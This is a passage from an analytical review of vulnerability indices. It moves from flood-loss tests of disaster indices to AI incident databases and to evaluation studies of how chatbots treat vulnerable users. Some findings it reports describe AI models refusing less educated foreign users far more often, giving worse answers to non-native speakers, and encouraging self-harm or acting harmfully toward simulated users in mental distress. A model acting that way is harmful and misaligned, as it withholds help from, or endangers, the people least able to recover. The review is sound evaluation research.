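*Ranking the wrong places* (Blando, 2026), the newest and harshest test, examined the Local Vulnerability Index, which the European Union publishes to compare regions before disasters. Blando compared losses among Italian provinces hit by the same flood, adjusted them for rainfall and runoff, buildings, population and income, and treated each province's average unexplained loss as its real vulnerability. This measure had a correlation of 0.078 with the index. The measure is noisy because most provinces had only a few floods on record, but a perfect index could still have reached a correlation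 of about 0.74.

Part of the reason is that 19 of the index's 49 components are national figures, which are the same for every province. Most of the rest reflects economic development, which had almost no relation to the losses.

Blando then rebuilt nine rankings for each year from 2010 to 2020 and compared them with later floods. The ten provinces that the index rated most vulnerable had 15.9 per cent of the later damage, less than the 20.2 per cent expected from ten provinces chosen at random. The ten that ranked highest on Italy's flood hazard map had 43.9 per cent, although Blando used the 2021 edition of the map, which included some information that was not available in the earlier years.

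A hazard map should predict flood losses better than a vulnerability index, because the index doesn't measure where water will go. A fairer test is whether the index predicts which provinces lose more from the same flooding. On that test, the index's correlation with later losses was 0.03. Reweighting its components using past losses raised the correlation to 0.42. The index also failed to predict losses across 1,142 European regions, where reweighting helped less. Blando measured losses relative to the size of a province's economy, so the study can't show whether the index predicts hardship.

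The indices have predicted some harms in some places, mostly weakly, and none has done so reliably across outcomes. This record justifies using them to decide where to look more closely, but not dividing up money by score alone.

### Designing a test that an index can fail

Researchers testing an index should name the expected outcome before looking at the data. Otherwise, they can try many outcomes and report the ones the index appears to predict. Rufat and colleagues suggest completing the sentence "If you are more vulnerable, then …" and explaining why the outcome should follow. They ran more than 100 tests, and at the 1 per cent level about one in 100 would look significant by chance. The usual strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0001. At that threshold, neither of SoVI's positive results is significant, and the CDC SVI's only significant result is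 the negative one for renters. Blando registered the main comparisons in advance, which prevents this kind of selection.

The outcome variable also has to measure what it is meant to measure. *Neighborhood Deprivation Shapes Post-Flood Population Losses in Pune and Bandung* (2026) uses the number of mobile devices detected in a neighbourhood to estimate how many people are there after a flood. The study acknowledges that a power cut or a closed road can also lower this number.

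A test of an index has to control for how severe the hazard was and how many people or homes it reached. Otherwise, the index can seem to predict losses that are due to differences in hazard or exposure. In Blando's data, the index correlated with losses at 0.25 across provinces from different floods, because provinces with high scores happened to be in floods with larger average losses. Among provinces in the same flood, with no other adjustment, the correlation was −0.013.

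Researchers should also test each indicator separately, because a composite index can fail when a misleading indicator cancels out a useful one. Blando cites a 2020 US study by Tellman and colleagues in which individual indicators predicted flood deaths and damage better than the composite did. Researchers can use the results to choose new weights, which they should then test on cases that weren't used to set them. Blando did this by leaving each province out when calculating the weights used to rank it.

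Finally, an index should beat simple alternatives, such as a random draw, a ranking by population or a list of where past damage occurred. In Blando's comparison, the published index did better than both equal weights and weights from principal components analysis, the two methods an analyst without loss records would be most likely to use.

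## Testing an AI vulnerability index against incident data

Incident databases are the closest AI equivalent of damage claims and death records. The main ones now contain thousands of cases and often note who was harmed. If the groups that an index rates as vulnerable appeared in them more often than others, that would not be enough to confirm the index, because the databases leave out people who encountered the same systems without being harmed and people whose harm nobody reported.

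### The three main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts reports from anyone through a web form, and its editors decide which to admit. Nearly all the reports are English-language news articles. Most contributors have submitted only one report, while a few, including current and former editors, have submitted hundreds. Each incident has free-form tags for the parties allegedly harmed, which can be as specific as one victim's family.

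By mid-November 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828. Two recent entries each count as one incident, although one covers a romance scam in Taiwan with more than 20,000 alleged victims and the other covers a couple in Florida whom scammers targeted with a fake picture of their missing puppy.

Which incidents are recorded also depends on what the editors look for. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched older local coverage for similar cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

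Some harms never qualify as incidents, because an incident has to be an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that did not meet this test. A chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice to people with weak English may do a lot of damage without ever producing an event.

The second database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, also relies on people to select and describe cases. The third, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the database draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models pick out incidents and "hazards" (events that could plausibly lead to harm).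 A model then reads three articles about each event and labels the affected groups.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, up from about 13,700 in late February, but its labels for affected groups are too coarse to test an index. One November entry is labeled "workers" because a company imitated a Polish voice actor's voice without his consent. Another uses "consumers" for the victims of a cryptocurrency theft worth over $400 million. Neither label shows whether the victims could afford the loss.

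*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three databases, removed duplicates and screened out OECD events in which AI had not contributed to actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD.

A language model then classified each victim as an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature. Its agreement with a second model was good, with a kappa between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. However, classifying the type of victim is much easier than judging how vulnerable the victim was.

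Even specialised incident collections can lack details of who was harmed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, but its data do not show who was harmed beyond a basic split between internal and external harms. The paper recommends recording whether the harmed party was a child using the system, another child, a carer or an institution.

### A third of incidents harm "vulnerable individuals"

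Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied how companies and others responded after AI did harm. They used all 962 incidents that the AIID held in March 2025, with 4,743 reports, and sorted the harmed parties into eight overlapping groups. Two of the three researchers labelled the incidents and checked each other's work. The public suffered harm in 39 per cent of incidents, users in 35 per cent and "vulnerable individuals" in 34 per cent.

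The categories have unusual definitions. "The public" covers people harmed in parts of ordinary civic life that they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital, as well as scam victims. "Vulnerable individuals" are people harmed because of a protected characteristic, such as elderly people whom scammers target or people who suffer disproportionately because they are poor.

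The 34 per cent is therefore circular as evidence for an index. The coders call people vulnerable because one of their characteristics led to harm, so everyone in the category was harmed. An 80-year-old who hung up on a scammer isn't in the data, and one who was hit by a delivery robot would be, but presumably not as a vulnerable individual if her age had nothing to do with it. To test whether age predicts harm, coders would have to record every victim's age, whether or not they thought it played a role, and compare the results with the ages of unharmed people who had encountered the same systems.

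Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get a better response than individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, for example, but opened an official investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. The researchers did not set out to test an index, and they warn that the AIID is not representative of AI harms. Still, these few cases suggest that an index should count a victim's power to demand an answer as part of adaptive capacity.

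### Adolescent girls and political elites

*Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) examines combinations of characteristics. The researchers used a language model with a structured set of coding rules to analyse about 5,300 reports on 1,200 AIID incidents. It identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identities, such as age, class and race, with 98 per cent accuracy. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. Harm was "amplified up to three times" at certain intersections: adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

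The result for adolescent girls is plausible, since students at many schools have used AI to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. An index that scores age and gender separately and adds the scores could miss a danger that depends on the combination. This is the most useful finding of the three studies for an index builder because it suggests a specific interaction to test.

The reports don't show that an adolescent girl is three times as likely as other people to suffer harm from AI. Showing that would require knowing how many girls and how many other people had encountered the systems, and what happened to those who never made the news. The 98 per cent figure is the model's accuracy in coding the reports and doesn't measure how well they represent AI harms.

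Politicians are probably exposed to more deepfakes than most people, but journalists are also far more likely to report a fake video of a minister than one of a shop assistant. An index tuned to match the AI Incident Database (AIID) might therefore rate cabinet ministers as a priority for help, even though they have lawyers, press officers and an audience, which most victims lack.

### How AI Harmonics ranks harms

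Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, ranked types of harm instead of groups of people. They used 816 expert annotations of AIAAIC incidents in March and April 2024. More than one expert could annotate the same incident, so there may have been fewer than 816 incidents. Each annotation links a type of harm, such as physical or financial, to one of nine affected groups.

The method first arranges the groups in order of severity. For illustration, Vei and colleagues used this order, from least to most severe: artists, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. For each type of harm, they then plotted a curve with the cumulative share of annotations on the horizontal axis and the group's rank, divided by nine, on the vertical axis. The score, called AIH, is the area under this curve. It simplifies to:

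AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / number of groups

If half of a harm's annotations concerned workers (rank 5) and half concerned vulnerable groups (rank 7), the average rank would be 6 and the score would be 5.5 / 9, or 0.61.

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

AIH's formula measures only average rank, although Vei and colleagues present AIH as a measure of how concentrated harm is. A harm that fell entirely on workers would score 0.5, the same as a harm spread evenly over all nine groups.

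The scores therefore depend on the chosen order. Political harm comes first largely because the general public and government are at the top of it. If the order were reversed, each score would become 1 minus its old value, so financial harm would rank first with 0.49 and political harm last with 0.15. Vei and colleagues found that the ranking of harms hardly changed when they randomly swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups. But they also calculated that the score for political harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86 across all possible orders.

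AIH cannot be used to test a vulnerability index, because calculating AIH requires first deciding which groups' harms are most serious, and the index is supposed to measure something close to that.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) avoids this by starting from the severity of each incident. It uses an MIT dataset, based on the AIID, that has 30 severity ratings for each of 1,498 incidents. If they are accurate, separate severity ratings would suit a test better than a fixed order of groups. Language models classify the incidents, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers.

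### When reports rank the groups the wrong way round

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents mixes at least three things: how many people are exposed, how often exposure leads to harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. As an equation:

Reports = people exposed × rate of harm × share of harm reported

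Suppose two groups of people encounter the same kind of AI system:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| People harmed | 500 | 300 |
| Share of harm reported | 20% | 5% |
| Reports | 100 | 15 |
| Reports as a share of people exposed | 0.10% | 0.075% |
| True rate of harm | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Suppose people in group Y are three times as likely to suffer harm as people in group X, but a larger share of the harms to X is reported. An incident database could then show almost seven times as much harm in X as in Y. Dividing by the number of people exposed might shrink the gap but still put X first. An index that correctly rated Y as more vulnerable would then fail a test against these reports, and one that rated X as more vulnerable would pass.

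Collecting ten times as many cases at the same reporting rates would only make us more confident in the same wrong order. The order reverses whenever X's reporting rate is more than three times Y's, and here it is four times.

Such gaps are likely because the things that make people vulnerable can also keep them out of the news, as may have happened with the housing benefit claimant who lost his flat. Richards and colleagues note that the media favour surprising or controversial cases, and Mengesha and colleagues add that slow, diffuse harms get less coverage than dramatic ones.

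Mengesha and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing the same harm in two periods. If the number of people harmed in Y rose from 300 to 400 and the reporting rate stayed at 5 per cent, reports would rise from 15 to 20, which correctly shows an increase of a third. This works for monitoring a trend, but a vulnerability index has to compare different groups at the same time, which would require the groups to have equal reporting rates.

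Even trends in incident data can depend on a few entries. In a case study of chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people and three concerned safety tests, so most of the 2025 estimate probably came from the other three. These were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

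There are also too few cases to test an index in detail. Dividing Bogucka and colleagues' 1,513 harmed subjects by two genders, five age bands, three social classes and four racial groups would make 120 combinations, with an average of fewer than 13 subjects in each. Separating types of harm, such as scams and benefit decisions, would make the groups even smaller. In an earlier study, *AI for All* (2024), only 60 of 551 AIID incidents involved gender. The MIT dataset has 42 incidents in its category for human-computer interaction, where cases of emotional reliance on chatbots would most naturally fall.

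### Surveys of people who have experienced harm

Representative surveys can find victims who never complained, and crime researchers have used them this way for decades. The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of households about crimes against them, and in recent years respondents had reported fewer than half of the violent crimes to the police. A similar survey on AI could ask all respondents about their exposure, any harm and whether they reported it, which would supply all three terms of the equation.

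The closest existing example is a survey of about 3,500 UK residents that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025. About two thirds said they had encountered AI-related harm at least a few times, most often false information, fraud or deepfakes. People can encounter a deepfake without losing money to it, so testing an index would require data on what people lost and how long they took to recover.

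Surveys also measure rare harms poorly. If one adult in 100 had a benefit payment wrongly stopped in a year, a sample of 3,500 adults would include about 35 of them, too few to compare vulnerable claimants with others. Many of the 35 might not know software was involved. Surveys measure scams better because more people experience them and victims usually know they have lost money, though they do not always know the caller's voice was fake.

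### What the law makes companies report

Compulsory reporting should reduce the media's influence on which cases become known. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and New York had passed AI-specific reporting laws by May 2026, with New York's due to take effect in 2027. The two state laws apply to a few companies that develop the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so a wrongly stopped housing benefit payment would not qualify.

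The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. But no authority has to combine or publish the reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. Researchers could test a vulnerability index against the reports only if they had access to them and the forms included the victims' circumstances.

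Most of these rules also treat incidents one at a time. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) contrasts this with EU rules that require banks and other financial firms to group computer failures with the same root cause. If a benefits agency had to do the same, 300 wrong decisions caused by one faulty data feed would become a single incident with a list of 300 people. Researchers could then check which of them recovered.

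### Court records and company figures

Court cases contain sworn evidence and often much more detail than a news article, but the people least able to cope are probably also the least likely to find a lawyer. However, many of the US health care lawsuits that Mansi and Riedl collected were class actions, brought on behalf of everyone in the same position. If a court orders an insurer to identify all patients whose care it cut on the basis of a prediction, the list will include people who never complained. That list would be far more useful for testing an index than the number of lawsuits.

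Companies seldom publish evidence of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to investors in US securities filings. The companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of these incidents. In their filings, they mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. US law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and harm to people who cannot sue or leave may not cost a company anything.

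When companies do publish figures, it matters which conditions each figure covers. *Designing escalation criteria* cites an OpenAI figure of about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, which appears too low to cover all three. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent showed signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

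Neither number measures harm caused by ChatGPT, since people who were already ill also use it. To produce data useful for an index, OpenAI would have to follow consenting users over time and compare those whose condition worsened with similar people who used the chatbot less.

### A study of wrongly stopped benefits

Benefit decisions are easier to study, because researchers can start from the agency's own files. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the city that stopped the two claimants' payments, the question could be, "When the city wrongly stopped claimants' housing benefit after a fraud alert, how many of them fell two months behind on rent or received an eviction notice within six months?"

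Suppose the city stopped 12,000 payments last year. Researchers would score all 12,000 claimants on the vulnerability index, using only information on file before the payment stopped. This could include savings, the share of rent the benefit covered, and whether the claimant had authorised a relative or adviser to deal with the office. They would then randomly select 2,000 claimants from the highest-scoring quarter and 2,000 from the lowest-scoring quarter.

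Reviewers who cannot see the scores would re-examine these 4,000 decisions, including those nobody appealed. If a fifth were wrong, each group would have 400 wrongly stopped claimants. At 45 minutes per file, the review would take 3,000 hours, or about a year's work for two people.

The study should use decisions from last year, for which the six months have already passed. A reviewer who finds an error in a current decision has to get the payment restored at once, which would cut short the harm that the study is trying to measure. With last year's decisions, the city can still compensate the people it wronged. Most of the outcome data should come from rent accounts and court records, because people who have lost their homes are the least likely to answer a questionnaire.

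The study also needs a comparison group, since people with no savings often fall behind on rent even when their benefits arrive on time. Researchers could take 5,000 high-scoring and 5,000 low-scoring claimants whose payments continued, matched to the others on rent, household size and earlier arrears. The results might look like this:

| Share who fell behind or faced eviction | High index scores | Low index scores |
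|---|---|---|
| Payment wrongly stopped | 20% | 10% |
| Payment continued | 12% | 4% |
| Difference | 8 points | 6 points |

In the first row, high-scoring claimants had twice as much trouble as low-scoring ones, but most of that gap would have existed without the wrong decision. The decision added 8 percentage points for high-scoring claimants and 6 for low-scoring ones, so a high score on the index was associated with only 2 points of extra harm. With these sample sizes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 7 points.

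The choice of comparison group can greatly affect a study's findings. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of risk-scoring software. Statistics Netherlands later examined whether this had led to more child protection measures, such as taking children into care. Affected families had experienced these measures more often than the average family, but the study did not find that they had experienced them more often than similar families outside the scandal.

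The city should decide in advance what result would count against the index, as in a good test of a disaster index. It might decide that the index is worth using only if a wrong decision does at least 10 points more damage to high-scoring claimants than to low-scoring ones. The index would then fail on the result above, because the whole interval lies below 10. An interval from 4 to 14 would be inconclusive, and the city would have to review more files. The index should also be better than savings alone at identifying the people who suffer most, because otherwise caseworkers could just check bank balances.

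Passing this test would show only that the index works for wrongly stopped housing benefit in that city. It might not work for scams, or in a city with cheaper rents and more legal aid.

The same files would also show how much reporting differs between groups. If 60 of the 400 wrongly stopped high-scoring claimants had appealed, compared with 200 of the 400 low-scoring ones, the appeal rates would be 15 and 50 per cent. The city could use those rates to correct its other appeal figures, at least while the appeal process stayed the same.

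## Using vulnerability to set evaluation priorities

A company about to release a chatbot might have specialists with time to read 1,000 test conversations. If they want to test for ten kinds of harm across eight groups of users and five settings, such as a phone app or a school's homework service, they have 400 combinations to cover. Dividing the conversations evenly would give each combination two or three, which is too few to learn much about any of them, so the testers have to choose which combinations to focus on.

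*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how the company chooses areas for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The considerations include where developers expect new capabilities, which content policies have caused trouble before, and how people will probably use the system. Users' vulnerability is not listed as a separate consideration. Incident reports can identify more harms to test for, but they miss many of the people harmed.

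### Weights and minimum coverage

A vulnerability estimate can enter the choice as a weight. Testers estimate the expected harm for each group and divide the conversations in proportion:

Expected harm = people exposed × chance of a bad answer × harm per bad answer

Vulnerability determines the last term. Alternatively, testers can guarantee every group a minimum number of conversations and distribute the rest by another rule.

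Suppose the chatbot has a million users, of whom 90,000 write weak English and 10,000 are in acute mental distress. Before testing, nobody knows the chance of a bad answer, so the testers assume it is the same for everyone. They estimate that a bad answer does twice as much harm to someone with weak English as to most adults, and 12 times as much to someone in distress.

| Group | By number of users | Weighted by vulnerability | Minimum of 200, rest by number of users |
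|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults | 900 | 750 | 560 |
| Weak English | 90 | 150 | 236 |
| Acute distress | 10 | 100 | 204 |

Suppose the estimate is wrong, and the testers think a bad answer is no worse for people in distress than for anyone else. The weighted method then gives that group nine conversations. If the chatbot says something dangerous in 2 per cent of conversations with distressed users, nine conversations have a 17 per cent chance of revealing it, compared with 98 per cent for 204. The testers may not discover their mistake, because they don't run the tests that would expose it. If they instead overestimate the harm and use a weight of 120, the distressed group gets 526 conversations and people with weak English get 79.

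With the minimum, the distressed group gets 204 conversations whatever the testers believe. If its members turn out to be no more vulnerable than other people, the company has run about 190 more conversations with them than it needed to, which is a fairly small mistake. A minimum also makes it easy to show that the company has met any legal duty to consider a particular group. But minimums of 200 conversations for thirty groups would require 6,000, and neither minimums nor weights help a group that nobody thought to list. For a budget of this size, it seems best to set minimums for a few groups and use weights for the rest.

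Standard sampling methods can also neglect small groups. Neyman allocation (1934) assigns tests to each group in proportion to N × S, where N is the group's size and S is the standard deviation of its results. This makes the estimate of the *overall* failure rate as precise as possible. If the chatbot failed 20 per cent of distressed users and 2 per cent of everyone else, distressed users would still get only 28 of the 1,000 conversations.

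S is unknown at the start, so *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) develops a way to learn it during testing. On a set of real online comments, this method had 7 to 14 per cent less error than equal allocation. Rules that took a few early results at face value could do more than ten times worse than the best possible allocation. One reason is that if a group's first two tests both pass, its results appear not to vary, and the rule may never test it again. The *TS-Neyman* method begins with at least two tests of every group, but it still aims for a precise overall average, so a company worried about a small group would have to add a larger minimum itself.

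Testers who care about the gap between groups can choose their queries to measure it. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly selects the queries likely to reveal the most about that gap. In an audit of hate-speech detection, the method reached its target error of 0.02 with 144 to 256 queries on average, while ordinary stratified sampling needed several thousand.

When nobody sets a minimum, health benchmarks can include very few questions about vulnerable users. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that questions involving self-harm or suicidal thoughts made up less than 0.7 per cent of the queries it examined. Of the 73 about suicidal thoughts, only nine were in benchmarks that test conversation, which is how a person in crisis would use a chatbot.

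### HALF: weights for settings

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, gave weights to the settings where people use a model. HALF measures bias, meaning how much a model's output changes with someone's stated gender, ethnicity or age, along with some related faults. It sorts nine settings into three bands:

| Band | Weight | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 | Medical decisions, legal judgments, recruitment, mental health assessment |
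| Moderate | 2 | Education, recommendations, translation |
| Mild | 1 | News summaries, general-purpose chatbots |

The weight depends on three criteria: whether the harm can be undone, whether the setting mainly affects vulnerable people, and how quickly bias turns into harm. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the bands and the 3:2:1 ratio are value judgments that users may want to change.

They ran eight models on 12 datasets. For recruitment, they matched 500 job advertisements with suitable candidates and changed only the identity stated in the CV. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision in 9.1 per cent of cases and the small Llama 1B model in 37 per cent. Each dataset gives a model a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the total is a weighted average:

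HALF = 100 × Σ(w × s) / Σw

According to the paper, the weights change the ranking substantially. With them, GPT-4.1 falls from second to fourth (fifth in the paper's table). But the published "unweighted" scores do not appear to be averages across the 12 datasets. For all eight models, they match the score on one dataset, a test of stereotypes called BBQ.

| Model | BBQ score × 100 | Published "unweighted" score | Plain average of the 12 scores | HALF score |
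|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 55 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3B | 37 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 1B | 23 | 22.9 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Llama 8B | 38 | 38.2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |

Compared with the true unweighted average, the severity weights only swap the ranks of o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini and of Llama 1B and Llama 8B, and no score moves by more than about three points. A small effect is expected, because half of the datasets are already in the severe band and the weights only raise that band's share to two thirds. HALF is therefore weak evidence that severity weights change which model looks best.

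The separate scores are more useful to a tester than the total. For example, o4-mini scored 0.76 on both medical datasets but 0.25 on education. These scores still need careful interpretation because each is relative to the other seven models. GPT-4.1's lowest score, 0.10 on one mental health dataset, reflects an average drop in accuracy of about 2.4 points (measured by F1) when the prompt mentioned someone's identity. The Llama models scored best on legal judgments mainly because they performed about equally badly for every group.

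HALF also assigns vulnerability by setting, so it can miss vulnerable people in ordinary settings. It puts general-purpose chatbots in the mild band on the grounds that users understand their limits and can look elsewhere. Mekky and colleagues say a chatbot designed for mental health support would count as severe, but a person in crisis may well open the general-purpose one already on their phone. None of the eight models tested is newer than May 2025.

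### The same answer for different users

Advice to put spare cash into a pension may be fine for someone with a steady salary and bad for someone who will need the money for rent next month. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested how much a safety rating depends on knowing the user's circumstances.

One study used questions based on Reddit posts, six on each of eight themes in health and personal finance. Professionals in those fields invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, taking into account money, health, isolation and access to help. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile.

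The answers averaged about 5, or "safe", for a generic user. The same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients and scored 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability. All three models showed this pattern in both fields.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users would get better advice if they mentioned their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. Ratings for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and the facts users said they would be most likely to mention, partly because the two lists were so similar.

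The main weakness is the judge, o3, whose ratings nobody checked against those of human experts. A model that reads a profile describing debt and illness might lower its rating almost regardless of the advice. The direction of the result is believable, but the drop could easily be larger or smaller than two points with another judge.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 widely used models and found that they failed to meet safety standards specific to the user, even when given information about that user. Prompting the models to reason step by step helped.

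### Who gets worse answers

Some users may also get worse answers to the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. Each question followed a short biography that indicated the user's education, command of English or country.

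On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography, and accuracy dropped most for users who were both. On the science questions, GPT-4's declines were small and not statistically significant. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 per cent of the time, compared with 3.61 per cent with no biography.

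These models are old, and people seldom give a chatbot their biography. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used newer models and varied the writing itself. They had a model translate real Chinese-language requests for help with writing tasks into English at different levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

They scored each prompt from 1 to 4 on features such as content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Each additional point on a feature was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, while a tenfold increase in model size was worth about 0.21 points. Going from 1 to 4 on the feature with the strongest association would therefore be worth about as much as making the model 100 times larger.

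Content, meaning how fully the user develops the request, was one of the features with the largest effects. A vague request gets a vaguer answer regardless of the user's English, so part of the gap may be due to missing information. Human reviewers gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, which suggests that some lost a little of it. Another model rated the answers, and its scores correlated moderately with people's (0.55). Zhou and colleagues did not test the closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can't tell from their study whether the gaps in the 2024 results for GPT-4 and Claude persist in those companies' newer models.

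Evidence from real users is rarer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, mostly about 40 per group, to try four shopping tasks each, such as returning an order, with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent completed 50.6 per cent of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though the second comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so these results may not hold for newer models. A failed return is a small harm, but the same gap in an agent that handles benefit appeals would be serious.

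### Tests for children and people in distress

Child-safety tests for AI models have multiplied in 2026. For *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), parents and clinicians annotated models' responses to risky situations, including adults who want help manipulating a child and children who are becoming dependent on the chatbot. Seven frontier models failed between 2 and 58 per cent of the time. Because the range is so wide, a test can at least help a school rule out the worst products.

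For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. When the wording hinted that a child was asking, models' safety scores rose by 8.6 to 46.8 per cent. Stating the child's age raised them by a further 9.9 to 30.4 per cent. A test in which every child gives their age will therefore make a model look safer than it is for children who don't give theirs.

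*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the studies on mental distress. It combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. A model played each of the 30 resulting users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model rated the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

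Scores were worst for simulated users with psychosis or mania and worsened as conversations went on. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims got significantly better treatment, so the vulnerability itself made a difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

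Claude models had played the users and judged the conversations, so Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest. Twenty-seven clinicians rated parts of the conversations. Their ratings correlated with the judge model's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41, so the model was about as reliable as a single clinician, and neither was very reliable. The simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, so the scores do not measure how often real patients would encounter them.

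Most such tests query a model directly, but the public uses products that add their own instructions and design. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) criticises earlier mental health benchmarks for overlooking this difference and tests companion apps as users encounter them. *DistressBench* (2026), which uses conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, warns that its scores do not measure real harm and that a high score does not justify using a model for mental health care.

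### Simulated users and small groups

Nearly all of these studies invented their vulnerable users, because doing so is cheap and avoids exposing real people, such as those who are suicidal, to a dangerous chatbot. But a model asked to play a poor or foreign user may produce a stereotype. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones. Politics explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent among simulated people. *VERA-MH* (2026), a mental health test that relies on simulated users, warns that stereotyping is a greater risk for personas who belong to several groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their invented biographies may be caricatures that exaggerate the results.

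Simulations can also miss real gaps. Seshadri and colleagues compared their human participants with simulated shoppers, who were more polite and asked more questions. Simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, whom the agent served worst. A company that tested only with simulated shoppers would have had the least accurate results for this second group.

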